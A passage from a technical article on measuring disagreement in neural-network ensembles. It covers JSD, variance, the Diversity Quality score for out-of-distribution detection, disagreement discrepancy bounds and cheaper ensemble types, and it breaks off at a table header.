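It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of $\log_2 K$ when all classes are equally likely, which is 2.32 bits for five classes. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities:

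$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k)\log_2\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$$

It is 0 if $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes the result because the weights come from $p$.

A natural measure of diversity is the mean KL divergence from the members to the averaged model. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_m(k)\log_2 p_m(k) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_m(k)\log_2 \bar{p}(k)$$

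The first term on the right is minus the members' mean entropy. In the second, $\log_2\bar{p}(k)$ is the same for every member, so averaging over members turns $p_m(k)$ into $\bar{p}(k)$, and the term with its minus sign becomes the entropy of the averaged model. Hence

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p}) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

This quantity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), and the right-hand side is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty introduced earlier. Rearranged, the equation splits total uncertainty into the members' own uncertainty and JSD. For the spring, the averaged model has an entropy of 1.54 bits, of which 0.78 is the members' own uncertainty and 0.76 is JSD. For the bolt, on which the members nearly agree, JSD is 0.009 bits.

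The next table compares three ensembles, each with three members, on a two-class problem. In the first two ensembles, one member predicts a different label from the other two, so both have the same label disagreement.

| Members' probabilities for class 1 | Label disagreement | JSD (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.48 | 0.284 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.45 | 1/3 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
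| 0.99, 0.99, 0.51 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.102 |

In the first row, JSD is the entropy of the average, $H(0.633) = 0.95$, minus the members' mean entropy, 0.47. In the second, all the entropies are close to 1 bit and the difference almost vanishes. The members there are three near-identical guesses that happen to fall on both sides of 50%. In the third row all three members have the same label, but one is far less sure than the others, and JSD is more than 40 times that of the second row. (The last column holds another measure, explained below.)

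JSD also has a maximum, and hedging cannot raise JSD above it, because JSD is highest when every member is fully confident. With five classes, the maximum is 1.58 bits for three members and 2.25 bits for eight, so JSD depends on ensemble size too.

Published values can also differ because of how they were calculated. Some authors use natural logarithms, which make every figure about 31% smaller than base-2 logarithms do. Fort and colleagues describe their JSD as an average over five networks, but their printed formula sums the KL divergences without dividing by five. If they computed what they printed, their 0.384 for separate runs on house numbers is five times the usual quantity. Their comparison between methods is valid either way, because they drew five networks for each.

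Gillis and Trappenberg contrast the entropy split with pairwise divergences, which compare members with each other rather than with the averaged model. One example is the mean KL divergence over all ordered pairs of members. If each member's zero divergence from itself is included, this mean equals JSD plus the mean KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the averaged model to the members. For the first row of the table, that is 0.48 + 0.65 = 1.13 bits. The extra term has no upper limit, so one member that gives almost no probability to a class the others favour can dominate the pairwise mean, whereas its effect on JSD is bounded.

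### Variance and the gain from averaging

The variance in the table has older roots. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied ensembles that predict a number, not a class. If the members predict $v_1, \dots, v_M$ with mean $\bar{v}$, and the true value is $t$, then

$$(\bar{v}-t)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (v_m-t)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (v_m-\bar{v})^2$$

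Each member's error is $(v_m - \bar{v}) + (\bar{v} - t)$, where $v_m$ is the member's prediction, $\bar{v}$ is the ensemble's average prediction and $t$ is the true value. Squaring this error and averaging over the members removes the cross term, because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. The ensemble's squared error is therefore the members' mean squared error minus the spread of their predictions, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The ambiguity does not depend on the true value, so an experimenter can measure it on unlabelled data.

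Since the left-hand side cannot be negative, the members' mean squared error is always at least as large as the ambiguity. High ambiguity therefore guarantees that the members have large errors on average. Large errors don't guarantee high ambiguity, because members can agree on the same mistake. Krogh and Vedelsby add that if all members have learned the training examples well, their errors there are small, so their ambiguity must be small too. An input with high ambiguity therefore cannot lie very close to a training example. This is a more rigorous version of the argument that training makes the members agree on familiar inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby used ambiguity to choose training examples for five small networks learning a square wave. For each new example, they drew 800 random inputs and labelled the one with the highest ambiguity. The ensemble ended up with clearly lower error than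 one trained on randomly chosen examples.

The same algebra works for classifiers if it is applied to each class in turn. The target is then 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Adding the squared errors over the classes gives the Brier score, and adding the spreads gives the variance:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{Brier}(p_m) - \mathrm{Brier}(\bar{p}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(p_m(k)-\bar{p}(k)\right)^2$$

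A lower Brier score is better, so the variance is exactly how much the ensemble improves on its members' mean score. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) makes this point but prints the left-hand side reversed, as the ensemble's score minus the members' mean. That can't be right, since it would make the variance negative. Suppose three members give class 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If class 1 is correct, their mean Brier score is 0.553 and the averaged model's is 0.269. If class 2 is correct, the scores are 1.087 and 0.802. The members' mean is higher by 0.284 in both cases, which confirms that the ensemble's score should be subtracted from it.

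Like JSD, variance is one part of total uncertainty, if uncertainty is measured by $1 - \sum_k p(k)^2$ instead of entropy. This measure is the probability that two labels drawn at random from $p$ differ. Abe and colleagues show that the averaged model's uncertainty, measured this way, equals the members' mean uncertainty plus the variance. In the same example, the members' mean uncertainty of 0.18 and the variance of 0.284 add up to the averaged model's uncertainty of 0.464.

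When every member is fully confident, the members' own uncertainty is zero, and the variance is the probability that two members drawn at random with replacement predict different labels. This equals pairwise disagreement times $(M-1)/M$. The factor is 0.67 for three members and 0.875 for eight, so variance grows with ensemble size for the same reason that disagreement with the averaged model does. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* gives an example with regression trees. As Wood and colleagues added trees, the trees' average bias and variance across training sets stayed constant, while the spread around the ensemble's prediction rose and accounted for the whole improvement. Multiplying the variance between members by $M/(M-1)$ removes this effect when the members are independent training runs of the same kind.

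### Why the right average depends on the loss

Designers often score classifiers by log loss (cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. By Jensen's inequality, the log loss of the averaged model is never higher than the members' mean log loss, and the difference between them is called the Jensen gap. The Jensen gap is the variance for the Brier score, but it is not the JSD for log loss. The table gives the gaps for members with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, whose JSD is 0.48 bits.

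| Score and type of average | Gap if class 1 is correct | Gap if class 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, ordinary average | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Log loss, ordinary average | 0.55 bits | 0.82 bits |
| Log loss, geometric average | 0.64 bits | 0.64 bits |

With the ordinary average, the gain in log loss depends on which class is correct, so no formula that uses only the members' predictions can equal it. Wood and colleagues prove this in general, and in that case they call the gain a "dependency" term rather than diversity.

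With the geometric average, the gap again does not depend on the label. This average multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, takes the $M$-th root and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here it gives class 1 a probability of 0.675, compared with 0.633 for the ordinary average. For neural networks, taking the geometric average is the same as averaging logits instead of probabilities.

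Wood and colleagues explain why each loss has its own average, which is the single prediction with the lowest mean loss when compared with all the members' predictions. For squared error, and so for the Brier score, this is the ordinary mean. For log loss it is the geometric average. The Poisson and Itakura-Saito losses lead to unscaled geometric and harmonic means. For all of these losses, using the matching average makes the ensemble's loss equal to the mean member loss minus a term that depends only on the predictions. For right-or-wrong scoring, the matching rule is a majority vote, but no rule gives a term that doesn't depend on the labels, as ensembles A and B showed earlier.

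The geometric average can have a lower or higher loss than the arithmetic average, depending on which class is correct. In this example, its loss is 0.57 bits against 0.66 if class 1 is correct, but 1.62 against 1.45 if class 2 is correct, because it puts more probability on the majority's wrong answer. Wood and colleagues claim only that the matching average makes the accounting exact, not that it predicts better, so their result doesn't show that designers should switch to geometric averages.

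The label-free term for log loss also reverses the KL divergence used in JSD, measuring it from the average to each member. Fredsgaard and Schmidt use JSD with the ordinary average because that average is more common, and they remark that the entropy difference would fit naturally into this theory if the average were geometric. In the example, however, the entropy difference around the geometric average is 0.44 bits, while the term in the theory is 0.64 bits. The theory does not support reading JSD as a gain in log loss under either average.

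The choice of measure may matter less in practice than the algebra suggests. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) measures diversity with the Jensen gap for log loss and finds it highly correlated with other standard measures for ensembles trained on CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues reached the same conclusions with KL divergence as with label disagreement. But measures that rank ensembles alike can still differ on individual images, as they did for the three small ensembles above.

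A large gap also doesn't show that an ensemble is good, because it measures only the improvement over the average member. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of 20-hidden-unit networks with ensembles of 100-hidden-unit networks on handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the ensemble of large networks had lower loss because its members were individually better.

### Choosing a measure

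Label disagreement with the averaged model is a sensible default for comparing an ensemble's behavior on two test sets. Readers can understand it without knowing what entropy is, it gives each member a score, and it refers to the label the system would output. Reports should also include the number of members, the number of classes and the ID error rates, since these determine how high the disagreement can be. Pairwise disagreement is better for comparing ensembles of different sizes. Fort and colleagues' curves are more useful than either raw disagreement rate for testing whether members of unequal accuracy make different mistakes on ID images.

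Label disagreement is too coarse to judge individual images. With eight members it takes at most nine values, and on familiar images it is nearly always 0. If the members agree unanimously on 97% of familiar images, even the strictest usable threshold flags only 3% of them, and no threshold gives the 95% acceptance that FPR@95 requires. JSD and variance are continuous, so they can rank images that have the same label count. Experiments would need to test whether that ranking separates familiar from unfamiliar images any better than the members' own uncertainty does.

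A diversity measure can explain how much averaging improves the predicted probabilities only if it matches the score used. Variance matches the Brier score, and the Jensen gap, which requires correct labels, matches log loss. When an input belongs to a class that was not in the training data, none of the classes the model can predict is correct. Improvement is then undefined, and a diversity measure can only show how much the members' predictions differ.

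## Combining the two diversities in one score

A designer choosing between several ensembles has two numbers for each, an ID diversity (IDD) that should be near 0 and an OOD diversity (OODD) that should be near 1. Thuy and Benoit proposed the Diversity Quality score to merge them. $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ is the harmonic mean of $1-\mathrm{IDD}$ and OODD:

$$\mathrm{DQ}_1 = \frac{2\,(1-\mathrm{IDD})\cdot\mathrm{OODD}}{(1-\mathrm{IDD})+\mathrm{OODD}}$$

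The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. It lies closer to the smaller of the two values, and it is zero if either is zero. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (2020) reports that this makes some researchers uneasy, because a zero in one value makes the other irrelevant. Thuy and Benoit want this behaviour, so that the score is near 0 when either diversity is poor and near 1 only when both are good. For example, eight identical copies of one network never disagree, so their IDD and OODD are both 0. This is the best possible IDD, which counts as 1 in the score, but the worst possible OODD, which counts as 0. The ordinary average would give this useless ensemble 0.5, while $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ gives it 0.

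Thuy and Benoit also argue that the harmonic mean is the most appropriate mean for ratios, citing a paper on firms' price-to-earnings ratios. In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) attacks the best-known score of this kind, but even he grants that the harmonic mean often suits rates. The argument works best, though, when the rates share a numerator. The F-measure $F_1$ combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that get flagged. Both have the number of correctly flagged cases as their numerator, so their harmonic mean is that number divided by the average of the two denominators. $1-\mathrm{IDD}$ counts agreements on one set of images and OODD counts disagreements on another, so their harmonic mean is not the rate of anything. The case for using it here therefore rests mainly on the first reason, how the score behaves.

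The two halves of $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ are closer to specificity and sensitivity, the shares of negative and positive cases that a test classifies correctly. Neither share depends on the number of cases of each kind, so doubling the OOD set leaves the expected $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ unchanged, whereas $F_1$ would shift. But this also means that the score does not account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) gives the example of a fraud detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of those it flags are legitimate. Similarly, an ensemble with an IDD of 0.01 and an OODD of 0.99 would score 0.99, but if one input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, a single member's disagreement would be a false alarm 91% of the time.

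### The case for a single number

Thuy and Benoit call judging the two diversities separately "mentally demanding and prone to error". Their better argument is that anyone who picks a winner from two columns of figures has already weighted them, usually without writing the weights down. A formula with an explicit weight makes the choice reproducible, and it lets managers set the weight while engineers choose the model. (The first version of the paper, *Reliable uncertainty with cheaper neural network ensembles* (2024), had the same formulas without this argument.)

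This seems right. Hand and colleagues similarly argue that a profile of several measures can leave two classifiers unranked, and that combining the measures by a formula amounts to defining a new one. The new measure then needs its own justification. *DIVERGE* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a similarly named but unrelated score, which combines the variety and quality of answers from a document retrieval system. It first rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 for each query, because their natural ranges differ. DQ omits this important step.

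Other researchers don't seem to have published work that uses or criticizes DQ so far. The objections below come from the formula itself and from the much older debate about the F-measure.

### A worked example

The guide to the reject package gives average diversities of 0.4265 on its made-up ID data and 0.6576 on its OOD data. Then $1-\mathrm{IDD}$ is 0.5735, and

$$\mathrm{DQ}_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5735 \times 0.6576}{0.5735 + 0.6576} \approx 0.613$$

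The package can also score each member separately, using that member's own two disagreement rates. The ten scores range from 0.584 to 0.635 and average 0.6125, slightly less than the 0.6127 obtained from the average diversities. Because the harmonic mean is concave, taking it of the average diversities can never give a lower result than averaging the members' scores.

The gap is negligible here because the ten members are alike. Suppose an ensemble has two members, both with an IDD of 0.01, whose OOD disagreement rates are 0.02 and 0.38. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.55, which average 0.29, but the score computed from their average diversities is 0.33. A paper should state whether it reports the average score or the score of the average diversities, especially for ensembles whose members differ widely.

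The weighted version of the score has a parameter $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{DQ}_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,(1-\mathrm{IDD})\cdot\mathrm{OODD}}{\beta^2(1-\mathrm{IDD})+\mathrm{OODD}}$$

Thuy and Benoit describe OODD as $\beta$ times as important as IDD. Taking reciprocals shows the actual weights:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{DQ}_\beta} = \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{IDD}} + \frac{\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\mathrm{OODD}}$$

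Because $\beta$ is squared, the OOD term has four times the weight of the ID term at $\beta=2$ and 16 times at $\beta=4$. In the package's example, the score rises from 0.589 at $\beta=0.5$ to 0.639 at $\beta=2$ because OODD is the larger of the two values being averaged. For an ensemble with an IDD of 0.01 and an OODD of 0.20, the score instead falls from 0.55 at $\beta=0.5$ to 0.33 at $\beta=1$ and 0.24 at $\beta=2$. Scores computed with different values of $\beta$ are therefore not comparable.

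### An ensemble that cannot tell the two sets apart

If members disagree equally often on both sets, so that $\mathrm{IDD}=\mathrm{OODD}=d$, disagreement on an image is no evidence either way. The sum in the denominator is then 1, and

$$\mathrm{DQ}_1 = 2d(1-d)$$

This is 0 at $d=0$, 0.32 at $d=0.2$ and 0.5 at $d=0.5$, where the members disagree on half of the images both in and out of distribution. An ensemble with an IDD of 0.01 and an OODD of 0.20 scores only 0.33. Anyone choosing by $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ would therefore pick the first ensemble, even though the second's members disagree 20 times as often on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones.

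Weighting makes the problem worse because it raises the highest score an uninformative ensemble can reach. That score is $(1+\beta^2)/(1+\beta)^2$, which is 0.56 at $\beta=2$ and 0.68 at $\beta=4$. The formula gives the same value for $\beta$ and $1/\beta$, so strongly favouring ID diversity doesn't help. The limit on OODD for eight confident members and five classes also caps $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ at 0.86.

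However, an ensemble with an ID diversity of 0.5 would stand out in Thuy and Benoit's plot of DQ against ID accuracy. Under the error-rate ceiling described earlier, either the member or the averaged model would have to be wrong on at least a quarter of the images. The example therefore counts against DQ as a standalone measure, but much less against DQ reported with accuracy. The next weakness affects accurate ensembles most.

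### Why ID diversity barely moves the score

If the earlier ensemble's IDD quadruples from 0.01 to 0.04 while its OODD stays at 0.20, $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ falls from 0.333 to 0.331. Raising the OODD to 0.2013 would make up the loss.

To see why, write $A = 1-\mathrm{IDD}$ and $B = \mathrm{OODD}$, so that $\mathrm{DQ}_1 = 2AB/(A+B)$. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DQ}_1}{\partial A} = \frac{2B^2}{(A+B)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DQ}_1}{\partial B} = \frac{2A^2}{(A+B)^2}$$

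A small rise in OODD therefore changes the score more than an equal fall in IDD does, by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1-\mathrm{IDD}}{\mathrm{OODD}}\right)^2$$

At an ID diversity of 0.01 and an OOD diversity of 0.20, the factor is $(0.99/0.20)^2 \approx 24.5$, so one percentage point of OOD diversity is worth about 24 points of ID diversity. Thuy and Benoit describe the score as giving the two equal weight, but the equal weights apply only to the reciprocals in the formula. The factor is squared because the score uses a harmonic mean. With a geometric mean it would be $A/B$, or about 5, and with an ordinary mean it would be 1.

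The harmonic mean gives more weight to the smaller term, as intended, but IDD enters as $1-\mathrm{IDD}$, which reaches its minimum only at an ID diversity of 1. No working classifier comes near that. A disagreement rate of 0.30 on familiar parts would be very poor in a sorting station, yet it still gives a fairly high term of 0.70. With OODD held at 0.20, raising IDD from 0 to the 3.75% ceiling for the industrial parts lowers $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ by only 0.002. When members are accurate, $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ is very nearly $2\,\mathrm{OODD}/(1+\mathrm{OODD})$, which ranks ensembles exactly as OODD alone would.

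The remaining effect, a drop of 0.002, is too small to detect above sampling error. With 1,500 ID images and 3,000 OOD images, as in Thuy and Benoit's test, the standard error of one member's $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ at this point is about 0.010, nearly all of it from OODD. The merged score therefore hides the change in IDD from 0.01 to 0.04, which is about five standard errors when measured directly.

Rescaling IDD by its plausible range, as *DIVERGE* does with its two quantities, would restore IDD's influence on the combined score but could easily give it too much. If the ensembles being compared have IDDs between 0.01 and 0.04, min-max scaling maps 0.01 to the best possible value and 0.04 to the worst, so the ensemble at 0.04 scores zero regardless of its OOD diversity. Adding another ensemble to the comparison could also change the scores of all the others.

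### Other summaries of the same ensembles

The table compares the alternatives on five invented ensembles of ten members each. A member dissents when its label differs from the averaged model's. The middle columns give the number of dissenters and the share of images with dissenters. The members agree on all other images.

| Ensemble | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | IDD | OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
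| P | 1 dissenter on 10% | 4 dissenters on 50% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Q | 4 dissenters on 10% | 4 dissenters on 50% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| R | 1 dissenter on 10% | 2 dissenters on all | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| S | 5 dissenters on all | 5 dissenters on all | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| T | 1 dissenter on 1% | 4 dissenters on 5% | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The next table summarises them in four ways. AUROC here uses the number of dissenters on each image as the score for OOD detection.

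| Ensemble | $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ | OODD − IDD | OODD / IDD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.33 | 0.19 | 20 | 0.725 |
| Q | 0.33 | 0.16 | 5 | 0.70 |
| R | 0.33 | 0.19 | 20 | 1.00 |
| S | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| T | 0.04 | 0.019 | 20 | 0.52 |

Reporting the two diversities as a pair is enough to settle some comparisons. P has the same OODD as Q and a lower IDD, so P is better on these two measures under any sensible weighting. The pair isn't enough to rank P against an ensemble with diversities of 0.05 and 0.30, since each is better on one measure. Hand and colleagues warn about this kind of incomplete ordering, but it is appropriate here because the ranking depends on how much each measure matters, which can't be determined from the diversities.

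The difference, OODD − IDD, correctly ranks S last. $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ is the harmonic mean of $1-\mathrm{IDD}$ and OODD, and ranking by the difference is the same as ranking by their ordinary mean, $(1 + \mathrm{OODD} - \mathrm{IDD})/2$. All uninformative ensembles have a difference of 0, including the eight identical copies discussed earlier. If a system receives equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and labels an image unfamiliar whenever a randomly chosen member dissents, it labels a share $(1 + \mathrm{OODD} - \mathrm{IDD})/2$ of them correctly. For P that is 59.5%, against 50% for a coin toss.

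The weakness of the difference is that equal increases in IDD and OODD cancel out, however high the two already are. An ensemble with an IDD of 0.41 and an OODD of 0.60 has the same difference as P, although its members dissent on about two in five familiar images. P would be far more useful where unfamiliar inputs are rare.

The ratio detects that case, falling from 20 for P to about 1.5 for the other ensemble. One member's dissent multiplies the odds that an image is unfamiliar by this ratio. If one image in 100 is unfamiliar, the odds before looking are 1 to 99. A dissent in P raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of 17%, while a dissent in Q raises them only to 5 to 99, or 5%, even though $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ is 0.33 for both. But the ratio doesn't measure how often members dissent. T has the same ratio as P but misses almost every unfamiliar image. The ratio is also unstable when IDD is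 tiny, since dissent on a few more or fewer familiar images can halve or double it, and it is undefined when IDD is zero.

AUROC uses information that the other summaries leave out. P and R have identical diversities, so any formula based only on IDD and OODD must give them the same score. But in R, every unfamiliar image has more dissenters than any familiar one, so a threshold at two separates the sets perfectly. In P, half of the unfamiliar images have no dissenters, so counting dissenters doesn't distinguish them from ordinary familiar images. The averages don't show whether disagreement is spread evenly over the unfamiliar images or concentrated on some of them, which may be what matters most for an alarm.

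A designer could also compute AUROC from mutual information (the JSD). Xia and Bouganis (2022) report that existing work favours this measure for OOD detection. It would produce fewer ties, but the AUROC would no longer be based on label disagreement.

AUROC can hide a large difference at the threshold in use, as it did for the scored parts earlier. Hand and colleagues give the same warning. P and Q differ by only 0.025 in AUROC, but if the system sends an image to a person when at least two members dissent, P sends no familiar images and Q sends 10% of them.

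### Setting β from costs

Thuy and Benoit suggest choosing $\beta$ by weighing the cost of a wrong prediction on an OOD input against the cost of asking an expert. They add that medical users might raise $\beta$ because mistakes in medicine are severe. Their package, reject, is likewise meant for settings where an error "can be more costly than asking a human expert", according to its home page. Thuy and Benoit give no formula for turning costs into $\beta$, and the obvious guesses at one are badly wrong.

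Suppose one part in 100 is unfamiliar and a missed unfamiliar part costs as much as 50 checks by a person. Suppose also that the system calls for a check whenever one particular member dissents, so that IDD and OODD are its alarm rates. The avoidable cost per part, measured in checks, is

$$0.01 \times 50 \times (1-\mathrm{OODD}) + 0.99 \times \mathrm{IDD}$$

A point of OODD is then worth $0.50/0.99 \approx 0.5$ points of IDD. In the score with $\beta$ included, a point of OODD is worth $\beta^2\left((1-\mathrm{IDD})/\mathrm{OODD}\right)^2$ points of IDD. At an IDD of 0.01 and an OODD of 0.20, this equals 0.5 when $\beta \approx 0.14$.

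So a designer who raises $\beta$ above 1 because a miss is worse than a check moves it in the wrong direction. At $\beta=1$ the score already weights one missed part as heavily as about 2,400 checks, because unfamiliar parts are rare and the harmonic mean favours OODD by a factor of 24.5. With $\beta=0.14$ the five ensembles come out in a reasonable order, with scores of 0.92 for P and R, 0.89 for Q, and about 0.50 for S and T. Calculating $\beta$ this way can therefore correct much of the problem.

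The repair works only locally. For an ensemble with an IDD of 0.04 and an OODD of 0.40, the same costs require a $\beta$ of about 0.30. No single value of $\beta$ corresponds to fixed costs, so using one $\beta$ to compare ensembles with very different diversities applies different costs to each. The F-measure has a related property. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) proves that the classifier with the best $F_1$ is also the best under certain fixed costs, but that these costs depend on the best achievable $F_1$. They weight a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm if that score is 0.5, and about 1.2 times as heavily if it is 0.9.

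The alternative is to calculate the expected cost directly, as Ferrer (2022) recommends in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. The user sets a cost for each kind of mistake and the class frequencies expected in use. Ferrer shows that $1-F_\beta$ is such a cost, with a miss counted as $\beta^2$ false alarms, divided by a quantity that grows with the number of cases flagged. If two systems have equal costs, the F-measure therefore favours the one that flags more cases, whether or not those flags are correct. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) advises against the F-measure altogether and recommends expected cost for every classification task.

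Ferrer also divides the expected cost by that of the best system that ignores its input. A system that scores 1 is therefore no better than the best fixed decision, a reference point that DQ lacks. For 10,000 parts at the prices above, accepting everything misses 100 unfamiliar parts, which costs as much as 5,000 checks. Checking everything wastes 9,900 checks on familiar parts, so the best fixed decision is to accept everything. The table gives the costs if a person checks every image with at least two dissenters, leaving aside any familiar parts that the classifier mislabels.

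| Ensemble | Needless checks | Missed parts | Cost in checks | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.50 |
| Q | 990 | 50 | 3,490 | 0.70 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 | 1.98 |
| T | 0 | 95 | 4,750 | 0.95 |

S has the highest $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ of the five and is the only one that costs more than having no alarm. A higher threshold would bring its normalised cost down to 1, but no further. The calculation needs a threshold, two prices and an estimate of how rare unfamiliar parts are. A laboratory comparing ensemble methods in general has none of these, which is the best reason to want a summary like DQ. Even then, reporting the two diversities separately, along with an AUROC, makes a weaker claim than reporting DQ and leaves out less information.

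### The disagreement discrepancy

The difference between disagreement on two datasets also appears, under another name and for another purpose, in work on shifted data. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the discrepancy between two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ as

$$\Delta(h,h') = \epsilon_T(h,h') - \epsilon_S(h,h')$$

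Here $\epsilon_S$ is the rate at which the two classifiers predict different labels on source data, which resemble the training data, and $\epsilon_T$ is the same rate on target data, which have shifted. When $h$ is a member of an ensemble, $h'$ is the ensemble's averaged model and the target data are an OOD set, this quantity is the member's OODD minus its IDD.

Rosenfeld and Garg have no ensemble to evaluate. They have one trained classifier $h$ and want an upper limit on its error on target images that nobody has labelled. If $y^*$ stands for the true labels, then by definition

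$$\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,y^*)$$

The last term is unknown, so they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with $h$ on source images and disagree with it on target images as much as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, replacing $y^*$ with the critic gives an upper bound on the error. That condition is an assumption, which explains the "almost" in the title. They justify it by arguing that the critic is trained to maximize the discrepancy, while the true labels were not chosen for that purpose.

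Suppose $h$ is wrong on 5% of source images, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source images and 28% of target images. The discrepancy is 25 percentage points, so the estimated limit on the target error is 30%. With 1,500 source and 3,000 target images, allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence adds about 8 points, which gives a bound of about 38%.

The critic is a linear classifier that takes the network's internal features or its logits as input. Training it to disagree needs a special loss when there are many classes. Rosenfeld and Garg derive one that falls as the logit for $h$'s label drops below the average of the other logits, and it produced larger discrepancies than two earlier losses. They tested the method on 11 image benchmarks. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, the logit version's bound was at least as high as the true error in 98.9% of cases,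 compared with only 12% to 30% for four existing ways of estimating the error. This caution also made its average miss larger, at 0.150 compared with 0.067 to 0.106.

Validity fell to 75% for networks trained by domain-adversarial methods, which push the network to give source and target images similar features. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this weakness. A critic that agrees with $h$ on one set and disagrees on the other in effect tells the two sets apart, so features that prevent this also keep the discrepancy small, whether or not $h$ is accurate.

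A large gap therefore has nearly opposite implications in the two settings. A large discrepancy between $h$ and its critic is a bad sign for $h$, because it shows that a simple classifier can match $h$ on the source data and still contradict it on much of the target data. For an ensemble, a large OODD − IDD is desirable, because the members' disagreement shows that their predictions are unreliable. The critic is also trained to make the gap as large as possible, while an ensemble's gap is whatever results from its training. The bound is useful only when the correct labels are among the known classes, since every prediction on a new class is wrong.

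## Comparing ensemble types by their diversity

A deep ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much compute and storage as one network. More efficient ensembles reduce this by letting members share weights or training time, but sharing can also make the members alike. Comparing the diversity of ensemble types on ID and OOD data is a direct way to check how much disagreement is lost. Two such comparisons had opposite results for BatchEnsemble, one of the most efficient methods.

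### Four cheaper ways to get members

A snapshot ensemble comes from a single training run. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, falls until the network settles on a solution, then rises sharply so the network moves to another. The designer saves a copy of the weights each time the learning rate reaches a low point. Training takes no more compute than training one network, but storing and running the copies takes as much memory and compute as a deep ensemble with as many members. Early copies differ more from the rest and are less accurate.

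Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, proposed training all members together around one shared weight matrix $W$ in each layer. Member $i$ adds two small vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top})$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The weight from input $a$ to output $b$ is thus the shared weight times $r_i(a)\,s_i(b)$. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, four separate networks need 262,144 weights. A four-member BatchEnsemble needs 65,536 shared weights and 2,048 numbers in the vectors. The computer never has to build $W_i$. It multiplies the input by $r_i$, applies $W$ and multiplies the result by $s_i$, so a single pass can handle every member.

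A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) ensemble fits its members into one network of ordinary size as subnetworks. This is possible because many networks can lose 70–80% of their connections without becoming less accurate, as *Reliable uncertainty with cheaper neural network ensembles* explains. The network takes $M$ images at once and has $M$ outputs, each of which learns to classify its own image. At test time the user enters the same image $M$ times and gets $M$ predictions. The ensemble needs only about as much computation and memory as one network, but the subnetworks have to split that network's capacity, so three or four is usually the best number. Repeating one image across the inputs during part of training lets the subnetworks share features, which makes them more accurate and less diverse.

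Monte Carlo (MC) dropout builds on dropout, a common technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. All the units are normally on at test time, but MC dropout keeps switching some off at random and runs each image through the network several times. Each run counts as one member of the ensemble. MC dropout stores only one set of weights, but each member needs its own pass through the network.

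### The industrial parts experiment

Thuy and Benoit compared a single network, a deep ensemble and the first three cheaper types on synthetic images of industrial parts. The networks were versions of LeNet-5, a small image classifier with about 81,000 weights. Thuy and Benoit trained them on 1,020 images of each known part, such as a hammer or a plug, and tested them on 300 images of each known part and 300 of each unknown part, such as a gear or a pin. They tuned the learning rate and other settings for each type on ID validation data, and averaged the results over five runs.

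The accuracy and log loss figures in the table are for ensembles of eight members, or three for MIMO. The resource requirements are multiples of a single network's and come from the paper's first version, where ensembles had ten members, or four for MIMO.

| Type | Accuracy on known parts | Log loss | Training time | Prediction time | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
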